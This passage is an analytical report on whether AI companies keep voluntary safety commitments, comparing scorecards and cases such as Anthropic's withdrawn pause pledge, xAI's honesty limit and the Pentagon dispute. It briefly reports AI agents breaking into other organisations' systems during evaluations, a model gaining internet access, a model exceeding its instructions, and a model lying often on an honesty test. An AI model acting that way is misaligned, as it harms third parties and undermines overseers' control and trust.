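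AI could do far more harm than any decision about an ice cream licence, and this changes how to weigh the cost to investors. Suppose that guardians delay a model, which costs the company $2 billion, and that the delay has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would cost the public $500 billion. The expected benefit is $5 billion, so the delay is worth it, even though investors bear the cost and there is a 99% chance that it prevents no disaster. Fried and Reiter accept that AI could threaten humanity and that guardians inside AI companies might therefore be useful.

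But they also object that if only one or two companies have guardians, others will take the opportunities the guardians refuse. This objection applies more strongly to AI than to ice cream. In the example above, if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, most of the benefit is lost, and the investors still lose their $2 billion.

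## Do companies do what they publicly promised?

Researchers have also scored AI companies directly, which gives better evidence than comparisons with other industries. Some checked whether companies kept a particular set of promises, others graded the wording of the promises, and others graded safety practices regardless of what the companies had promised.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing reports on what the models can and can't do. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether companies kept them.

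In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the White House text, and scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They adapted the method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. Two researchers independently assigned all 480 scores and agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports.

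The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none met all three indicators. Anthropic was the only company to say that it had a programme for detecting threats from insiders. (The body of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the 17% in Wang and colleagues' abstract.)

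The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. Half of the companies made no audio or image models and received most of the points automatically, which raised the average. The other eight averaged 84%.

### How a company earns a point

One of the companies' vaguest commitments was to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. The White House did not define "empower". Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

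Only Google and Inflection, a smaller chatbot developer, passed. The evidence was that they had made trust and safety assessments part of their launch preparations and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed because the researchers found no public document showing that its team had power, though the team may still have had it. With this point, OpenAI's total would have been 87%.

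The researchers were more generous on other indicators. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A yes-or-no score also can't show how well a company kept a promise. OpenAI received every point for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

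The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. OpenAI's bug bounty program, for example, excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI both points for bug bounties. OpenAI may have widened its program in the second half of 2024, or the assessors may have applied different standards to the commitment's vague wording.

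Meta did answer the criticism that it had apparently not tested whether its models could copy themselves, a test mentioned in the White House text. A spokesperson said that Meta had instead tested models for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication. This is a reasonable substitute, but it isn't the test Meta had promised.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is easier to check, because the signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies made the promise at the Seoul summit and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

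By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework for severe risks, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

In the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). These are among the clearest broken promises, because checking whether a framework exists doesn't depend on a grader's judgement. But counting published frameworks leaves out the large differences between them.

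### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, compares the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores them on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%, and gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". The scores cover only the text of the frameworks, not whether companies followed them.

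Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding and comes from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median. Companies can't easily dismiss that figure as unrealistic, because each of those provisions has already been adopted by at least one AI developer.

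Governance makes up a quarter of the overall score. The criteria cover who makes decisions about risk, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audits, board oversight, risk culture, and transparency. The gap between typical and best practice was widest in this category: the median score was 20%, while a company that copied the best provisions would score 75%. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

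G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came second on governance and third overall. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

A company that writes only that it "may consider" a pause can hardly breach its policy, so it could score badly in Stelling and colleagues' assessment and still keep all its promises. A company could also score well and break its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

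The evaluation is out of date for Anthropic because it covers the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, publishes its index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They based the grades on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

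The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, and it now promises only to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if rivals behave less cautiously. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

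This finding is more reliable than the grades, since anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new ones. But it is only about the frameworks' wording. The reviewers did not show that any of the four companies had carried on after reaching a threshold at which it had promised to pause.

On whistleblowing, the reviewers did compare policy with conduct. They considered Meta's policy to be of reasonable quality but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies.

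Mistral objected to the index, telling Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the approach penalises developers who release their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. This is a fair complaint about any measure that rewards a company for controlling how people use its models. But Mistral has also not published the framework it promised in Seoul, and releasing weights doesn't explain why, since Meta published one while releasing the weights of its own models.

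A low grade isn't always evidence of a broken promise. Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F for safety frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute says Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government regulates them in other ways.

### Where the scores disagree

The table shows the three sets of scores side by side. A dash means the company did not sign the White House commitments or had no framework to assess.

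| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Governance part of the framework score | Overall safety practice, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 49% | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 35% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | 12% | C (2.01) |
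| Meta | 67% | 21% | 15% | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | – | 16% | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Google DeepMind scores well above Meta in the AI Safety Index but one point below it in the evaluation of frameworks, a gap too small to mean much. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta committed more explicitly to analysing how harm could happen and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The index also counts things outside the frameworks, such as safety research and the testing of particular models, so Google DeepMind may do more about safety than Meta while promising less.

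OpenAI and Anthropic also swap places. OpenAI leads on the White House commitments by one indicator out of 30. The two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all scores, and a different decision on a single point could have produced a tie. The index's letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the full text of the index lists it as a C+ in one place.

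The broad pattern across the three lists is more reliable than the exact ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top of all three, and xAI scores lower than both in every assessment that includes it.

### What the scores can't show

All three projects depend heavily on what companies publish, so they often count a lack of disclosure as a failure. Most White House signatories may well protect their model weights without describing how, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. But for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company disclosed something relevant, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

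Relying on companies' own reports also rewards those that describe themselves well. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful because it can't verify them. A company with careful lawyers and a large communications team could gain points without making any model safer, and one with good practices could lose points because it publishes little about them.

Graders also decide how much each topic counts. Wang and colleagues counted all 30 indicators equally. Seven are about public reporting and three are about securing model weights, so a company that left its model weights unprotected could still have scored 90%. In the evaluation of frameworks, Anthropic's narrow lead depends on its governance score. If only the other three parts had been averaged, OpenAI would have led by about 33% to 29%.

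Readers can't rework the AI Safety Index in this way, because each expert chose how to weigh the indicators and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Two of its 37 indicators also favour companies that cooperate with the institute or share its outlook: whether a company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Axios notes that several experts on the panel are prominent commentators on the dangers of advanced AI.

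Good scores for procedure may not predict good conduct either. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. One incident doesn't discredit the index, and the reviewers had warned that companies were paying too little attention to the risks models pose before release. But they were grading whether OpenAI tested for dangers, and the attack showed that the tests could cause harm themselves.

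The hardest question to answer is whether the promises changed anything. Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit with the first group's ordinary business. Every signatory published information about its models' capabilities, but a company would do this anyway to attract customers.

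Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies. He has an interest in thinking so, but more companies answer the survey now than when it began. But for the first time, xAI did not answer.

To isolate the effect of a promise, researchers would need a comparison like the one in Raghunandan and Rajgopal's study of the Business Roundtable's signatories, which relied on federal records of violations. No comparable record exists for AI developers, although the incident reports California now requires could start one.

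## Do commitments change decisions when keeping them is costly?

Without such a record, the best evidence comes from individual decisions in which a company had something to lose by keeping its word. Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies dropped or failed to meet several promises. They also gave up money or time several times, possibly because of earlier commitments.

### What would count as evidence

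Suppose a developer's safety framework requires certain safeguards to work before it releases a model that can help with cyberattacks. The model is ready before the safeguards are, and a rival has just launched a similar product. The developer waits three months and loses customers. If nothing else would have made it wait, the framework changed its decision.

Four features make this example convincing. The developer wrote the text before the decision, so it can't be an excuse invented afterwards. The condition it set had been met. Waiting was a real sacrifice, which matters because companies keep easy promises anyway. And no other cause, such as an accident, a lawsuit or a threatened staff walkout, would have been enough by itself to make the developer wait.

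Showing that a promise failed to bind a company takes less evidence than showing that it did. If the company published the promise before the situation it covers arose, then broke it when keeping it was expensive, that shows the promise was too weak. The company may still have had a better reason than cost, such as having learned that the promise was a mistake.

This approach misses promises that affect decisions early. If a promise leads a company to build its safeguards a year ahead, the company never has to choose between keeping the promise and launching on time.

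### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to find out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power increased fivefold, it would be only 4% of the new total.

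Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to the promised amount of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. Outsiders can't measure the shortfall without figures from OpenAI.

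The pledge applied from the start, so OpenAI could not argue that a condition hadn't been met. Keeping it was expensive, because OpenAI could use the same chips to train products or serve ChatGPT's users. OpenAI could say that the four years don't end until July 2027, but it has disbanded the team that was supposed to use the computing power. The board crisis of November 2023 may have contributed, since Sutskever, the pledge's most senior supporter, lost his board seat and some of his influence. But a promise that lasts only while one executive has influence isn't much of a constraint. Staff pressure didn't save the pledge either, because OpenAI disbanded the team when its leaders left.

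### Permission to follow rivals

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two danger levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

The same April 2025 update lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The provision allows OpenAI to loosen its rules in response to the kind of dangerous race it had promised to leave in the 2018 stop-and-assist clause.

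The clause weakens every other promise in the framework, because the least careful competitor's conduct can now give OpenAI a reason to relax them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any such adjustment, so the clause isn't a broken promise.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place before going further. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use biological or similar weapons.

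On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced these rules with version 3.0. By July, it had revised the policy four more times without restoring the pledge. The table compares *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead without adequate safeguards | "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" | Recommends safeguards for the whole industry; "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
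| Protecting the most capable models from theft by states | Required | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic plans ambitious security research |
| A model that could do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No such threshold |
| Plans for future safety work | Requirements | Public goals, on which Anthropic grades its own progress |

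The old pledge always had an exception, which Williams and Freund follow through its earlier versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put the 2024 exception in a footnote, and many readers took the pledge to be binding.

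Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and explained it in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues first that Anthropic could not have met the later requirements, which were generally understood to include protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection by then without a pause that might last years.

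Karnofsky also thinks that a lone pause would achieve little, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. Anthropic also could not easily prove that it had stopped for a good reason. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from its model was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky worries that a company that stopped on such inconclusive evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

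Karnofsky's last reason concerns the pressure on staff, who knew that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pledge did influence people, but it pushed them towards finding that a model was safe. This is a serious problem for any promise that takes effect only when the company itself decides a threshold has been crossed.

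Karnofsky disclosed in an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. But his account of the pressure is more believable because it is an awkward admission for Anthropic.

### The critics' answer

Many critics accept that rules need updating but say Anthropic had presented this one as different. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, one writer recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another says people had relied on the pledge in career decisions. A third objection is that nobody has committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Zvi Mowshowitz expresses the same concern in "A Matter of Trust", the subtitle of his response, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

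Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The wording of version 2.2 supports the critics, since an ordinary reader would expect Anthropic to keep "a public commitment" even after finding it burdensome.

Anthropic did not strictly break the pledge, because it says the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It withdrew the pledge before keeping it was expected to require a large sacrifice. It also had another reason, since Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND Corporation report that found the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible". That finding is a good reason to drop the security requirement, but a weaker reason to drop the general rule against going ahead with unacceptable risks, because Anthropic could always have kept that rule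 by waiting.

The withdrawal apparently had no legal consequences either. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher points out that Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. If she is right, only the vague promises in the framework were enforceable, because the detailed ones were in a voluntary policy.

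### What the old policy achieved

The same policy also provides the best example of a promise that worked. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show that the model was safely below a threshold. Anthropic applied this kind of rule in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 without proof that its new model could really help someone make a weapon.

The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Karnofsky says researchers prioritised them largely because of the policy. Keeping them running also required many departments to cooperate on tasks such as building them into the product, helping customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and deciding who should be exempt. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something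 very much like the policy.

This case meets the first two conditions well, because the text was written beforehand and its trigger had occurred. The burden was real but moderate. Anthropic describes it as reasonable, and the company did not have to cancel a major model or delay one for long. The evidence on other causes comes from Karnofsky, who worked on the policy and admits he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

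The record on security is less clear. Karnofsky says employees disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop even skilled colleagues with authorised access from stealing a model, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met it without some of the measures it introduced.

### A numerical limit at xAI

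xAI set a much simpler condition. According to Gallagher, it said in its August 2025 framework that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

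This is the clearest breach among these cases. xAI chose the limit itself, the model was far over it, and keeping the promise would have meant delaying one product. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. The limit may have begun to influence xAI, or the model may simply have happened to score slightly better than it needed to.

It is less clear whether Google kept the promise in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones. Outsiders could not tell whether it had done so before the release.

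### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-known case of an AI company accepting a loss to keep a commitment. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. After Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The designation allowed the government to stop its contractors and suppliers from using Anthropic's products, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

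Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and in the latest reported step, on 18 November, the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

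In January Anthropic had published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. The law professor Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that it does not cover specialised models such as those Anthropic supplies to the armed forces, and concludes that the real limits on the Pentagon were "contractual, not constitutional". So Anthropic was defending contract terms that predated the dispute and that a customer wanted it to give up. Such terms are easier to defend than a general principle because both sides have already agreed to them.

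The direct cost turned out to be small, since the whole contract was worth about 0.6% of the $33.2 billion Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. But in February Anthropic could not have known how many military contractors would stop using Claude, or how much further the government would go. It kept its position after the designation, when the cost was much clearer.

The founders' beliefs, or concern for the company's reputation among staff and recruits, could alone explain the refusal. The contract probably made refusing easier, because Anthropic only had to keep existing limits. Those limits were also narrow. Abiri notes that the armed forces were still using Claude to help identify targets when the United States attacked Iran in March.

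The appeals court's ruling could make future promises harder to keep. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused some researchers' questions and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. They treated this as a reasonable sign that Claude might fail during a mission, even without hostile intent. A company that takes its restrictions seriously can therefore look like an unreliable supplier. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

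### The limited release of Claude Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. This looks like a costly safety decision, because Anthropic could have sold access to everyone.

It is hard to credit the Responsible Scaling Policy for Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos. Version 2.2 had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. The closest it came to recommending such limits was a promise to study the risk and consider restricting or phasing access to models with advanced cyber abilities. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed even the references to cyber operations. Anthropic made that change a few weeks before it limited access to Mythos.

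Fear of the consequences is enough to explain the limited release of Mythos. If criminals had used the model to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and perhaps new laws. A limited release also helps Anthropic commercially, because it saves scarce computing power and advertises how capable the model is. The older policy may still have led Anthropic's staff to see phased access as a normal option, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

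### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses of 2026 followed three incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during evaluations. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored.

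The July attack alone could explain OpenAI's first restrictions, which applied to models that could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI's safety framework may explain some of the later ones. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which the framework requires safeguards during development. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

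OpenAI added these measures when it judged that Astra might have crossed a threshold, more than two weeks after discovering its part in the attack. This timing is the best evidence that OpenAI's framework affected an expensive decision. But a company whose models had just broken into another firm's systems might have taken the same precautions without any framework. OpenAI also said in August that it wanted to revise the framework.

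The September incident is enough to explain OpenAI's next pause. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September and used the time to strengthen its defences. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's pause is even harder to attribute to a promise. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Six months earlier it had withdrawn its pledge to pause, so the incidents themselves seem to have prompted the decision. The risk of being sued by the organisations they had broken into may also have influenced both companies. Staff pressure may have too, but there is little public evidence of it.

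Karnofsky wrote in February that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The summer's pauses are consistent with his claim, since they lasted weeks and most were better explained by an incident than by a policy.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September the press reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that internal tests had found problems with the model's safety and alignment and with how it handled tasks without authorisation. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay rather than a cancellation. That is consistent with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, in which OpenAI wrote that it was holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra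 when it needed "more time to meet our safety standards".

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably put OpenAI at a serious disadvantage, since Anthropic had released a strong new model, Claude Opus 5.5, the week before. It is less clear which published standard GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet. Under the April 2025 framework, only biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities could trigger required safeguards, while long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards were research topics. OpenAI may have held the model back because of the framework's cybersecurity threshold, but the reported problem was that the model exceeded its instructions.

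OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When it proposed them publicly on 29 September, after the press had reported the decision, it called them "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They therefore can't count as an earlier commitment that compelled the decision.

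Several other causes might have been enough to make OpenAI wait. It was dealing with two recent incidents, and federal regulators had begun to examine the industry. Business customers don't want a model that does things they haven't authorised, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

### How long is "as long as is necessary"?

The leaders of both companies have also made broader promises about the pace of development. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down. The journalist Andrew Moran quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

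Amodei went further on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said Anthropic would pace its own training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times. He added that it would not give in to business or political pressure. He did not make this conditional on what competitors do.

According to Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, without waiting for others to do the same. The other steps for controlling the pace of frontier AI development depend on the rest of the industry taking part. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic will likewise follow the strictest recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

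Suppose Anthropic needs six more months to be confident that a new model is safe, and a rival is about to launch an equally capable one. Under Amodei's promise, Anthropic would wait, but its policy says it may go ahead if it explains its reasoning in a published Risk Report, a regular assessment of its models' dangers. It might argue that the marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what rivals already create, is small. Williams and Freund note that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report that relies partly on this argument. Approval would give the trustees a say over a particular model, which they don't otherwise have, but it would not require Anthropic to wait.

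Amodei argued that the listing strengthened Anthropic's resolve by improving its finances. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and the listing raised roughly another $79 billion. But thezvi also quotes a report that Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, or $45 billion to $64 billion a year, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Anthropic could afford to delay a model for some months, but "an extra year or two" without better products would be much harder.

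OpenAI has made a similar promise about AI that improves itself without human involvement. It says developers should not pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Neither company has said what evidence of safety would be enough, so neither promise has a definite trigger. By December 2026, neither promise had faced a clear public test.

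### Are flexible promises kept more honestly?

Abiri takes the sceptical view that voluntary principles last only until they become inconvenient. He blames the design of companies rather than bad faith. His example is advertising, which Altman called "a last resort" in 2024 and OpenAI announced in January 2026. The computing pledge and xAI's honesty limit support his view better, because calling advertising a last resort left OpenAI free to use it. Gallagher recounts that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made a similar prediction in July 2024 about policies like Anthropic's.

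The Pentagon dispute is harder for Abiri to explain, since Anthropic kept its position when that was very inconvenient. He credits the company for this but argues that the use of AI in war should not depend on the moral strength of one chief executive. That is a good argument for legislation, but in making it he also concedes that a company sometimes keeps a commitment even when doing so hurts it.

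Karnofsky instead concludes that companies should promise less and mean it. He thinks the best goals are ambitious but achievable, and that employees work towards them because failure would embarrass the company and annoy its leaders. If admitting danger would trigger a ruinous pause, staff have a reason not to admit it. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but reached a similar conclusion. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a commitment that it would not have followed.

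The argument is strong for honest reporting but weaker as a defence of flexibility in general, because the promise that worked best in these cases, ASL-3, was fairly strict. It helped that Anthropic could meet it without giving up too much. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises of this kind, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying very capable models.

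Flexible promises are also harder to check. Karnofsky acknowledges nothing in the new policy forces a Risk Report to be good. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and pressure those with poor ones. But Anthropic can now keep its policy while doing something the old version prohibited, so a record without breaches would be weaker evidence of good conduct than before.

The table applies the four conditions to each case. ASL-3 comes closest to meeting them all, at a moderate cost.

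| Case | What happened | Text came first | Condition met | Cost of keeping to it | Another sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | Reportedly not kept | Yes | Applied at once | High | Possibly Sutskever's loss of influence |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Promise made conditional | Yes | No known use | None yet | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2025 | Kept | Yes | Yes | Moderate | None obvious, but the evidence comes from Anthropic |
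| xAI's honesty limit, 2025 | Broken, on a plain reading | Yes | Yes | One product delayed | xAI says the limit did not apply |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | Withdrawn | Yes | Not yet | Potentially very high | Some requirements were unachievable |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Refused the terms | Yes, in a contract | Yes | Small directly, uncertain overall | Founders' beliefs, reputation |
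| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Limited release | Only a promise to consider it, since deleted | No formal threshold | Lost sales | Liability, scarce computing power |
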